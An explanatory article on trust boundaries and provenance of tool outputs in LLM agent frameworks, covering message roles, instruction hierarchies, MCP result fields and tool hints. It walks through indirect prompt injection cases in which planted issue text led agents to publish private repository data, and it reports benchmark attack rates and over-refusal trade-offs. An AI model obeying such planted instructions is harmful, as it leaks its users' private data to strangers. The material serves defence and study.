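# Trust boundaries and the provenance of tool outputs in LLM agent frameworks

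## Where the text in an agent's context comes from

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program that carries out tasks by letting a language model call tools, such as functions that read files, fetch web pages, send mail or change database records. An agent framework is the software that runs the model in a loop, passes it messages and executes the tool calls it generates. The text that reaches the model this way comes from many sources. The developer who built the agent and the user who gave it a task have a right to direct it, but the sender of an email it opens does not.

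In computer security, a trust boundary is a point where data or requests need checking because they pass between parties that deserve different degrees of trust. Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from and what it has passed through since. Enforcing a trust boundary depends on provenance, because a framework cannot apply a rule about who may direct the agent without some record of who wrote what.

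### The agent loop

The framework first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces its next message or tool call. Initially, the context contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model then generates either a message, which the framework shows to the user, or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments, such as the name of a file-reading tool and the path of a file.

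At this point the model has only proposed a call. The framework parses the proposal, applies any checks it has, such as asking the user to confirm, and executes the call. It then adds the tool output (whatever the tool returned) to the context and runs the model again. The model chooses its next step based on the longer context, and the loop continues until the model answers without calling a tool or the framework stops it. Text added in the second round is normally still there in the tenth, so it can affect calls that have no obvious connection to the one that fetched it.

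Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, point out that typical frameworks join instructions, requests and retrieved documents into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model processes, and that the model applies the same computation to all of them. Frameworks do mark each message with a role, such as user or tool, but the marks are also tokens, and an outsider's text can imitate them. A model may still learn to tell instructions from data most of the time, but it cannot verify the difference because nothing in its input proves where the text came from.

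### The parties and an example

An agent involves several parties besides the developer and the user. A model provider trains the model and usually runs it, the framework's authors determine how calls are executed, and an operator runs the tool server, the program that carries out a tool's calls. One company may fill several of these roles. The remaining parties are the people who wrote the content a tool fetches. They have no agreement with the others, and they may or may not know that an agent will read their words.

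The following sections use one example. A company keeps several private code repositories and a public one, where anyone with an account can open an issue to report a bug or request a feature. The company's developer builds an agent to triage the issues, which means sorting them and giving a first reply. The agent has three tools: one reads issues, one reads files in the company's repositories, including the private ones, and one posts public comments. The user is a project maintainer who asks the agent to deal with the new issues.

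Agents like this are in ordinary use. GitHub's documentation page *IssueOps* describes an assistant that starts when someone opens an issue, analyses the title and description, and replies in a comment. GitHub released the product behind it, Agentic Workflows, in public preview in June 2026 (GitHub, 2026).

After a few rounds of the loop, the context of the example agent contains the following.

| Text in the context | Who wrote it | Authority over the agent |
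|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The developer | Sets the agent's job and its limits |
| Request to deal with new issues | The maintainer | Sets the task for this run |
| Tool names and descriptions | The operator of the tool server | Explains the tools, sets no tasks |
| Titles, bodies and comments of issues | Anyone with an account | None |
| Files from the repositories | Company staff, and outside authors of any code the company has copied in | None, unless the developer has named a file as a source of instructions |
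| Error messages and formatting | The framework or the tool server | Reports what happened |
| The agent's own earlier messages and calls | The model, working from all of the above | None of its own |

The last row causes trouble because a model's summary of an issue restates a stranger's content in the model's words, and a framework that records only the immediate author will attribute that content to the model. Files, which have their own row, can also contain untrusted text. *GitInject* (2026), a study of agents in automated build and test pipelines, lists code comments from third-party dependencies among the untrusted content these agents read, along with issue bodies, outside contributors' descriptions of their proposed changes, and web pages. The same agents hold a token with access to the repository and can post comments and execute shell commands.

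How the developer deploys the agent determines where the trust boundaries are. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes the security design of Agentic Workflows, explains that everything in one run of GitHub's automation system shares a trust domain by default. An agent in that domain could read other components' credentials and interfere with the tool servers. GitHub therefore runs the agent in its own container and logs activity at the firewall, the proxy to the model and the gateway to the tools.

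At such boundaries a service usually checks who is calling (authentication) and what the caller may do (authorisation). In the example, the agent sends a credential with each request, and the repository site establishes that the request comes from the company's agent and that this agent may read private files and post comments. Many services issue such credentials through OAuth, a standard for delegating access. These checks cover the agent but not the text that led the model to make the request.

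### Tools, servers and other people's words

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside programs and data. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the specification released that month, divides the work among three components. The host is the application that runs the model, handles user consent and enforces security policy. For each connection, the host creates a client that communicates with exactly one server. The server is the program that offers tools, either on the user's machine or over the internet.

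The protocol keeps servers apart. The full conversation stays with the host, and each server should receive only the information it needs, with no view into the other servers. This protects the user against a server that collects too much. It does much less to limit a server's influence on the model, because the host combines the outputs of all the servers in one context. In the example, an issue from one server and a private file from another would both appear in that context, even though the two servers had no contact.

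A trustworthy server can also return text written by a stranger. The issue-reading tool works correctly when it returns an issue exactly as its author wrote it. Trusting a tool is therefore separate from trusting its output. Trust in the tool depends on the server's code and its operator, while trust in the output depends on everyone who could have written what the tool fetched. The Model Context Protocol project makes a similar distinction in a post on the hints that servers may attach to their tools. Most of the hints help a client decide whether to ask for confirmation before a call, but the hint that a tool reaches outside parties also matters after the call, because of what the output might contain.

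A trusted tool can return text written by an attacker, as the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). The company planted instructions in an issue on a public repository. When the repository's owner asked an agent to look through the open issues, the agent fetched data from the owner's private repositories and published it in a pull request that anyone could read. The official GitHub server had worked as intended, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching it.

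### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

This was a case of prompt injection, in which someone without authority over an agent places text in its input and the model follows that text as an instruction. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says he coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack that makes a database execute part of a visitor's input as a command. He separates it from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its own restrictions. The distinction matters because a developer who mistakes prompt injection for a kind of jailbreaking may well leave it to the model provider, even though the people at risk are the developer's own users.

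In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker leaves text where an application is likely to retrieve it, without using the application directly. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the method on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools. They argued that retrieval makes data and instructions harder to tell apart, so that processing a retrieved page is close to running a stranger's program. Nearly all the attacks that matter for tool outputs are indirect.

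The underlying fault is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at a company that sold computer time. The company's compiler had permission to write to its own system directory so that it could keep a file of usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

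Every check in this story gave the correct answer. Hardy attributed the failure to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, with no way to state which it meant to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The triage agent can easily become one. Someone who files an issue has no right to read the company's private files, but the agent does. If the issue's text leads the model to propose reading a file and posting its contents, the repository site receives two requests that the agent is authorized to make.

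Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would have written the debugging output using the reference that the user supplied, and a user without access to the billing file would have had no such reference to supply. It is not obvious how to apply this to agents. The compiler's user entered a file name in a field meant for file names, so a programmer could see which request came from whom. Someone who writes an issue has no separate field for requests. The text enters as data and becomes a request only inside the model, so somebody would first have to establish which text a tool call came from.

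### When the combination becomes dangerous

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb for spotting agents that an attacker can use to steal data. Such agents have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Willison advises users to avoid combining all three, since nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection with complete reliability. The triage agent has all three, and each of its tools supplies one. Users can also create the combination by accident when they add servers that are harmless alone, which is why the Model Context Protocol project describes the risk as a property of the whole session.

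A case reported in July 2026 matches the running example almost exactly. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the security company Noma tested an Agentic Workflow that read issues, had read access to the organisation's private repositories and answered in public comments. A crafted issue was enough to make it publish the contents of a private file in a comment, which was the kind of output it was set up to produce. GitHub's safeguards did not prevent this.

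The rule covers only theft, however. According to GitHub's own threat model, an agent with no access to secrets could still flood a repository with pointless issues or insert objectionable links. Private data can also leak without an attacker. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine tasks across several trustworthy MCP servers, with recognisable fake credentials planted in the files and databases. They looked for cases where an agent read a credential in one place and wrote it across a trust boundary. On tasks that called only for something derived from the data, such as a summary or a script, between 11.5% and 41.3% of runs leaked in this way, depending on the model. A filter that looks only for hostile instructions would not have caught these leaks.

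### Measuring attacks and usefulness

Much of the research on defences reports results on one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated environments (an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank) and 97 user tasks, some of which require chains of up to 18 tool calls. It also has injection tasks, each of which states an attacker's goal, such as sending money to a given account. The attacker's text goes in places that an outsider could realistically control and that the agent will consult as it works. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gave 629 security cases. The current version has 949, according to *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, and all of the increase is in the workspace environment.

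AgentDojo measures utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and attack success rate, the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Researchers report utility both without attacks and under attack. Ordinary code determines both measures by inspecting the state of the environment after the run, for instance by checking whether money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that deceived the agent might deceive the judge as well. The original definition of utility under attack requires that the user's task succeed without adversarial side effects, whereas *SecOPD* describes it as success on the user's task, which allows a single run to count as a success for both the user and the attacker.

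Attack success rate and utility mean little without each other, since an agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark that generates new attacks, reports a less extreme example. With a detection filter called PIGuard, the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro fell to zero, but utility without attacks fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

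The same experiment shows how much a low attack success rate depends on the attack used. In 2024 the best agents completed fewer than 66% of AgentDojo's tasks, and attacks on them succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. DeepSeek-v4-Pro withstood the standard attack more than 90% of the time with no defence. Newly generated attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases overall and 13.2% in the banking environment, both higher than the standard attack's rates on the undefended model. *AutoDojo* also found that attacks tend to succeed more often when the user leaves more of the decisions to the agent, as when a maintainer asks only that it deal with the new issues.

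## Message roles and the ranking of instructions

The role that a framework attaches to each message is the most basic record of where the text came from. OpenAI (2025) defines five roles in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. System messages come from OpenAI itself, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the end user. Assistant messages are the model's own output, and tool messages hold what a program returned. The application sets the role of every message. The model writes its own messages and can choose which tool to call, but it does not generate the role labels.

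Microsoft and Anthropic expect the system message to hold the developer's instructions, so "system" refers to a different author than in OpenAI's scheme. In the triage agent, the standing instructions go in a system or developer message, the maintainer's request goes in a user message, and every issue, file and error arrives in a tool message.

A framework stores messages as separate records, each with a field for the role. When software joins them into the single token sequence that the model reads, it marks each message's role with special tokens before and after the text. Only these few tokens distinguish the maintainer's request from a stranger's issue. The model responds differently to the same sentence in the two positions only because it was trained to do so.

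### Three published policies

Microsoft's security guidance for Agent Framework, its software for building agents, lists a trust level for each message role. Only system messages are trusted, and developers must never put outside text in them. User, assistant and tool messages are untrusted. Assistant messages are included because the model is an external service whose output the framework does not control. Microsoft therefore tells developers to check the arguments of every tool call as they would check input to a website, for instance by confirming that a file path lies inside an allowed directory. In the triage agent, this check would protect files outside that directory no matter whose text prompted the call.

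OpenAI ranks instructions in what it calls the chain of command. Root rules rank highest. They come only from the Model Spec and OpenAI's policies, and nobody can override them. System, developer and user instructions follow in that order, and then guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override. Tool messages, assistant messages and quoted text in a message of any role have no authority, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information.

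OpenAI makes an exception for delegation. When a user asks a coding assistant to implement a feature, OpenAI expects the assistant to follow the project's README file and its AGENTS file, which holds notes for coding agents, because the user has implicitly given those files some authority. The model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage, the model should ask first. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and tell the user what it assumed.

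Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) identifies three "principals" on whose behalf its model Claude acts: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Claude should trust them in roughly that order, although operators cannot override certain protections for users. Tool results, search results and shared documents are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account when deciding how to carry out the user's wishes.

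Anthropic applies the same rule when one copy of Claude directs others. Outputs from the subordinate copies count as conversational inputs, even though a Claude model wrote them. This partly solves the problem of summaries, since a stranger's request gains no authority when a subordinate model restates it. Anthropic also separates a source's reliability from its authority. Claude may reasonably believe the output of a well-established programming tool and doubt a poor website, but it isn't bound to follow instructions from either.

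| Role | Agent Framework | Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Highest trust; no outside text allowed | OpenAI's own rules, above developers | Usual place for the operator's instructions |
| Developer | Not listed separately | Below system, above user | Covered by the operator |
| User | Untrusted | Authority to set tasks within higher rules | A principal, with somewhat less latitude than the operator |
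| Assistant | Untrusted | No authority | Outputs of subordinate copies are information |
| Tool | Untrusted | No authority unless someone delegates it | Information, never commands |

The policies seem to disagree about the user because they are written for different readers. Microsoft advises the programmer whose code executes the calls, while OpenAI and Anthropic describe how the model should behave. A maintainer can have full authority to set the agent's task and still paste in text that someone else wrote.

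All three companies deny tool outputs any authority of their own. This is harder to apply when the task itself is to act on tool outputs, as in issue triage, because nearly every issue asks for something. Both kinds of request arrive in tool messages, but the maintainer would want the model to correct a typo in the documentation and would not want it to quote a private configuration file. OpenAI and Anthropic leave the model to judge which requests to follow. OpenAI suggests considering which call produced the output and how much control the user has over its source. An AGENTS file in the current project deserves more trust than a stray file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. The message role does not include these details, so OpenAI asks developers to describe each tool well enough for the model to judge. Protocol metadata can carry some of this information.

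### Training a model to follow the ranking

In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the ranking as a training goal called the "instruction hierarchy". It placed system messages first, user messages second and tool messages last. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*, that work used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and language models judged the responses.

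OpenAI has since added the developer level. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the four-level ranking a precise form. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Going down from system to tool, let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role. Then:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response belongs to both sets;
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if none does.

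Each role can therefore narrow the set of responses that the roles above it allow, but cannot expand it. If the developer requires English and the user asks for two sentences, the response must be two sentences in English. An instruction in a tool output to reply in French has no effect because the developer's requirement rules out every French response.

Read literally, this rule is weaker than the statement that tool outputs have no authority. An issue may contain a request for the agent to include a private file in its reply, and that request may contradict nothing the developer or maintainer wrote. The intersection is then not empty, so the model would comply under the formula. Wallace and colleagues avoided this result by counting requests for unrelated tasks as conflicts, according to the summary in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026). It is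 safer for a developer to explicitly prohibit sharing private files, so that such a request creates a conflict.

*Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (OpenAI, 2026) describes three difficulties that OpenAI had met in training and that Guo and colleagues' IH-Challenge dataset addresses. First, a model may break a rule because the task is too complicated, and the failure then looks like a mistake about which instruction takes priority. Second, language models that grade responses make errors. Third, a model can score well by refusing everything that looks suspicious.

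The tasks are therefore very simple. Each has a high-priority instruction, such as to output only valid JSON or to keep a PIN secret, and an empty slot for a lower-priority message. A short Python program checks whether a response obeys the high-priority instruction, whatever goes in the slot. During training, a second model without safety guardrails fills the slot. It tries a message on the model in training, receives the program's result and revises the message until it stops or its budget runs out. The model in training then answers the final version several times, and reinforcement learning makes the answers that passed more likely. The second model always attacks the latest version of the model in training, so the attacks get harder as training goes on.

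One group of tasks contains harmless requests that look forbidden, and a refusal counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and its helpfulness on safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini in this way and compared it with the original. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Most of those benchmarks set a system or developer instruction against a user's, so the average is better evidence of how the model handles users who try to override developers than of how it handles tool outputs. In the two evaluations of prompt injection, robustness rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set, but only from 88% to 91% on the public CyberSecEval 2. The training slightly lowered some other scores. The model's win rate in chat against the older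 model o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

The perfect result on the internal set came from attacks fixed in advance. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people, with bounties for success, to attack the models on IH-Challenge tasks, and let them revise their messages after each failure. The participants broke 36.2% of the tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one, or 7.1% when a second copy of the trained model checked each response. Guo and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model, and the attacker's success rate rose as its training continued. The gains are large, but a perfect score on a static test does not show that a model can withstand a person who keeps trying.

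### Moving untrusted text into a tool message

If training has taught models to give tool messages the least weight, a developer should be able to make any text safer by placing it in one. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) tested this idea on language models used as judges, which grade answers that may come from other models. Developers usually paste the answer into the judge's prompt, where text in the answer could influence the grade. Gros and Gleave instead added a made-up call to a tool that retrieves the answer, and supplied the answer as the tool's result.

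The study compared five prompt layouts on seven models acting as judges. The first layout put everything in one user message. The second moved the judge's instructions to the system message, and the third also moved the answer being judged into a mock tool result. The last two repeated the second and third, with an explicit warning that the answer was untrusted. The judges had three tasks: marking school mathematics answers right or wrong, scoring chat responses out of ten, and choosing the better of two responses.

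Gros and Gleave had other language models write the attacks so that every layout would be attacked equally hard. An attacking model had seven turns to improve a single text that had to work on 20 items, and Gros and Gleave then tested the best text on 60 new items. They ran 18 such searches for each combination of task, model and layout. The table gives average attack success rates on the mathematics task for four of the models.

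| Model | One user message | Instructions in system message | Answer in mock tool result | System layout with warning | Tool layout with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |

The tool layout was measurably worse in 29 of the 60 comparisons that Gros and Gleave could make across all tasks, and better in one. The other 30 were inconclusive. The pattern was clearest in the mathematics task, where the tool layout was worse in 17 of 21 comparisons. A plain warning was sometimes far more effective. It brought GPT-5.4 down to 2% when the answer was in the user message, but had no such effect when the answer was in a tool result.

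Gros and Gleave suspect that the cause is how models learn to use tools. In training, a tool result is usually a source of truth, such as the output of a calculation, so a false claim that someone has already checked the answer may be more convincing in a tool message. If so, models learn to disregard orders in tool messages but believe factual claims in them, and an attacker does not need to give an order when a false claim would achieve the same goal.

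The models tested were judges, not agents in a loop, and individual searches varied widely. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning. When Gros and Gleave replayed the mathematics attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with a medium reasoning setting, the success rate against the tool layout dropped from 97% to 27%, and the tool layout no longer did worse than the others. Those attacks were developed against the model without reasoning, so new attacks developed against it with reasoning might succeed more often. Even so, a developer should measure the effect of moving text into a tool message before relying on it.

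### Several authors in one message

A role identifies the channel through which text arrived, and many authors can share a channel. When the triage agent reads an issue, one tool message may contain a stranger's report, a second stranger's reply and a comment by the maintainer, all with the same role. If the maintainer's comment contains a decision that the agent should respect, the model cannot use the role to rank it above the rest. The text may include the comment author's name, but how reliable that name is depends on how the tool formats its output and whether a stranger can imitate that format.

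User messages can also mix text from different authors. The Model Spec describes the user role as both input from end users and a catch-all for data that a developer wants to provide. A user may also paste in an article without reading all of it. OpenAI asks the model to infer where such text begins and ends and to treat it as if it were in quotation marks. It advises developers to put outside text in a special block for untrusted text where one is available, and otherwise in a structured format such as JSON, which has rules for escaping characters that could be mistaken for the end of the data. This lets developers mark parts of a message separately, but it still depends on the developer knowing which parts came from outside and on the model treating the marked text as untrusted.

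### Forged message history

Roles are only as reliable as the software that assigns them. OpenAI lets developers send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that the model never generated. This is useful for testing and for resuming a conversation, but the model has no independent memory to compare with the history it receives.

The developers of Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents in Python and TypeScript, warn that an agent treats its message history as trusted input. If an application accepts the history as part of each web request, the sender can add a tool result that no tool returned, and the model will base its next step on it. For example, the sender could give the triage agent a false record that a file is public.

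The Python version of the kit has a more direct problem, because if the last message in the supplied history is a tool call, the agent executes it without running the model first. Whoever wrote the message has chosen the tool and its arguments. Better training of the model cannot prevent this because the model takes no part in the decision. An application can prevent it by stripping tool calls from the end of the history, but forged tool results elsewhere in the history would still reach the model. Strands Agents therefore recommends that applications build the history themselves or load it from storage that only they can write to.

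Microsoft similarly warns that someone who gains control of the storage for saved Agent Framework sessions could change message roles and so give outside text more trust. Extensions that supply memories or retrieved documents can also add messages in any role, including system. If such an extension saved notes on past issues and later inserted them as system messages, a stranger's words would receive the framework's highest level of trust without an attacker having to break into anything.

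### Whether a model can know who is speaking

Even if every message has the correct role, a model may fail to act on it because the ranking is learned behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of the company's current models, and states that its production models do not yet fully match it. Training cannot cover every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may fall short of its constitution.

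In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how a model represents roles internally. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers for each of five roles, then trained a simple classifier to predict which markers surrounded a given token from the model's internal activations. Because only the markers differed between roles, the classifier could learn only their effect.

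The classifier also responded to style when applied to real conversations. In one test on the open model gpt-oss-20b, text written in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% inside user markers. Across four models, text that sounded like a user but arrived in tool markers scored between 76% and 88% as user text and less than 20% as tool output. The classifier's score also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the injected text was least confused with a trusted role to 70% where it was most confused.

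Bhattarai and Vu argue that no amount of training can guarantee the separation of commands from data. They set three conditions for a real separation: whether an input is a command must depend on an authenticated channel and not on its wording, a trusted component must be able to check this before anything runs, and nothing classed as data may trigger an operation reserved for commands. A model that receives one stream of tokens and classifies them by content fails the first condition. They therefore conclude that some text must have a nonzero probability of making the model treat data as a command. The same holds for a second model that screens the stream for attacks, since it also classifies by content.

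A provider could answer part of this objection by removing imitation role markers from incoming text, so that only genuine ones remained. Ye and colleagues' measurements suggest that this would not be enough, because the markers in their tests were already genuine and style still had more influence than they did.

The reply to Bhattarai and Vu is that the probability of a successful attack can be very small without being zero, and that training has been reducing it. Bhattarai and Vu accept that training lowers attack success rates and claim only that it cannot provide a guarantee. The practical disagreement is therefore about how low the rate gets against someone who keeps trying. As Ye and colleagues report, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that people who adapted their attacks could defeat nearly every model that had done well on standard tests. The 2026 success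 rates against Guo and colleagues' trained model and in *AutoDojo* are much lower, but the tests differ too much to show a trend, and neither 2026 test gave attackers unlimited time.

Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. People attacking Guo and colleagues' trained model succeeded in about 0.4% of attempts, down from 1.5% for the original model. If each attempt independently had a 0.4% chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 175 attempts. A stranger can make another attempt on the triage agent by filing a new issue.

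## What the tool protocol records about a result's origin

A message role shows that text came from a tool, but not which tool returned it or who wrote it. MCP gives the host more information, because a server returns each result as a record with several named fields. In the July 2026 version, those fields describe the result's format, its intended reader and when it last changed. No standard field identifies the content's author or indicates how far to trust it.

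### The fields of a tool result

Suppose the triage agent reads issue 41 through an MCP server. The client sends a numbered request, and the server might return this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "{\"number\": 41, \"state\": \"open\", \"author\": \"sam-k\", \"body\": \"The export button does nothing.\"}",
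        "annotations": {
          "audience": ["assistant"],
          "priority": 0.8,
          "lastModified": "2026-11-30T09:12:00Z"
        }
      }
    ],
    "structuredContent": {
      "number": 41,
      "state": "open",
      "author": "sam-k",
      "body": "The export button does nothing."
    },
    "isError": false,
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/serverInfo": {
        "name": "issue-server",
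        "version": "2.1.0"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The `id` repeats the number of the client's request. A `resultType` of `complete` means the call has finished, while `input_required` means the server needs more input first, such as the user's account name.

The `content` field is a list of items, each of which can be text, an image, audio, a link to a resource, or an embedded resource. A resource is data, such as a file, that a server offers under its own address. The `structuredContent` field holds the result in a form that a program can process directly. According to the Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, the reference for its Python software kit, earlier versions allowed only a JSON object (a set of named values) in this field, and the July 2026 version allows any JSON value.

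The `isError` field is true when the tool itself reports a failure, for instance because the model supplied a date in the past. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page recommends that clients show these errors to the model so it can correct its arguments and try again. The error message arrives in the same `content` list as any other result. If a tool fails while parsing an issue written by a stranger and quotes the line that caused the failure, the model receives the stranger's text as part of the error message.

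Each content item can also have three optional annotations, which the Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) page defines:

- `audience` lists the intended readers, who can be the user, the assistant or both.
- `priority` is a number from 0 (entirely optional) to 1 (effectively required).
- `lastModified` is the time of the last change.

Clients can use a result's annotations to filter content, choose what goes into the context and sort by date. The `audience` annotation is easy to misread as a statement about authorship because its values, `user` and `assistant`, are also the names of message roles. When a server marks content `assistant`, the content is intended for the model to read, whoever wrote it.

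The server sets all three values, so a host that uses `priority` to choose between several servers' content lets each server promote its own. The modification time is more useful for security. If the server reports it accurately, a host could detect that someone had edited an issue after the maintainer last looked at it.

### Knowing the server but not the author

The client knows which server answered because it sent the request over its connection to that server and received a reply with the same request number. It does not need the server's name in the `_meta` metadata field. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that servers report this name themselves, that the protocol does not verify it, and that clients should not rely on it for security decisions. Two servers can also share a name or offer tools with the same name. A host that combines several servers should therefore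 attach its own connection identifier to every tool and result.

Resources come closest to having a standard field for origin, since each has an address. The address of a file in a repository may be enough for a host to look up the file's history. However, the server chooses the address, and a `file://` address need not refer to a real file. The specification recommends that servers use `https://` only for pages the client can fetch directly, and another scheme for pages the server downloads itself. A page from the open web may therefore have an address that does not show where it came from.

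The example includes an `author` field, but the server's developer invented that field. A host written for this particular server could compare the author's name with a list of maintainers. A general-purpose host cannot determine that `author` refers to the person who wrote `body`, and another server might call the field `login` or omit it.

### What an output schema can check

A server can publish an output schema in a tool's definition. The schema describes the structure of `structuredContent` in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing data. For the issue tool, it could require `number` to be an integer, `state` to be `open` or `closed`, and `author` and `body` to be strings. The server must then return results that conform to the schema, and clients should check that they do.

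This check catches missing fields and values of the wrong type. It also prevents strangers from putting instructions in fields such as `state`, which accept only a short list of values. The `body` field has to accept whatever people write in issues, so a valid body may be a bug report, a false statement or an instruction to the agent. A schema can establish that the `author` field contains a string, but not that sam-k wrote the body.

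Separate fields still help when one result contains text from several people. A stranger who types a maintainer's name into an issue changes only the `body`, and a program that reads the structured data will not confuse that name with the `author` field. The model can confuse them once the host has turned the result into text.

A host can also check one version of a result and pass another to the model. To support older clients, the specification recommends that a tool with structured content repeat it as JSON in a text item, as in the example above, but the schema covers only the structured version. In one of the specification's own examples, which returns a list of users, the text item is an English sentence instead of a copy of the data. If a host validates the structured version and gives the model the text, the model receives content that was not checked against the schema.

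The server also supplies the schema, so a dishonest server can publish one that accepts anything, or one so complicated that checking it overwhelms the client. The specification therefore advises clients to limit schema size or processing time, and forbids them to fetch parts of a schema from the network automatically unless someone has enabled that feature.

Servers must also "sanitize tool outputs", but it is unclear what this would involve for an issue tracker, since removing every request from the issues would defeat the tool's purpose.

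### Hints about what a tool does

Since March 2025, MCP has also allowed a tool's definition to include hints about its behaviour. The table lists the four hints that matter for security, with values a server's author might reasonably choose for the triage agent's tools. The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that are not read-only.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | Read issues | Read private files | Post comments |
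|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | True | True | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite, not only add | True | – | – | False |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | – | – | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside parties | True | True | False | True |

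By default, a client should assume that a tool without hints can modify or destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with external entities. The client must also treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a server it trusts.

Only the open-world hint relates to a result's origin, and it is imprecise. The Model Context Protocol project notes that "external" could mean outside the company's network or just outside the user's computer, depending on where the server runs. Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, points out that the hint also combines two risks. In the triage agent, it is true both for the tool that brings in strangers' text and for the tool that sends text out. No hint shows that the file-reading tool returns private data, so a host cannot identify Willison's lethal trifecta from the hints alone.

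Clients have mainly used the hints for other purposes. Dumbris reports that Visual Studio Code's Copilot asks for confirmation before calling any tool not marked read-only, ChatGPT's developer mode labels tools "READ" or "WRITE", and Claude Code runs read-only tools in parallel. All three rely on the read-only hint, which does not indicate who wrote a tool's output. In the triage agent, Copilot's rule would let the model read issues and private files without confirmation, and would prompt the maintainer only when the model tried to post a comment.

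### The dispute over hints that nobody can verify

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, questioned the value of the hints during review of the original proposal. According to the Model Context Protocol project's account, he thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but he wondered what a client could do with a hint it had no reason to believe. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic, who wrote the proposal, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title. The reviewers settled on a compromise in which all annotations are hints, clients distrust them by default, and each client decides how much weight to give them.

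Ignoring a server's hints does little harm if a client follows the defaults. The client treats a tool without hints as dangerous in every respect, so a hint can only make it less cautious. A client that ignores the hints may ask for unnecessary confirmations, but it will not miss a warning. This argument is weaker in practice because many servers publish no hints and many clients do not apply the cautious defaults. If a client assumes unmarked tools are safe, an accurate warning can make it more cautious.

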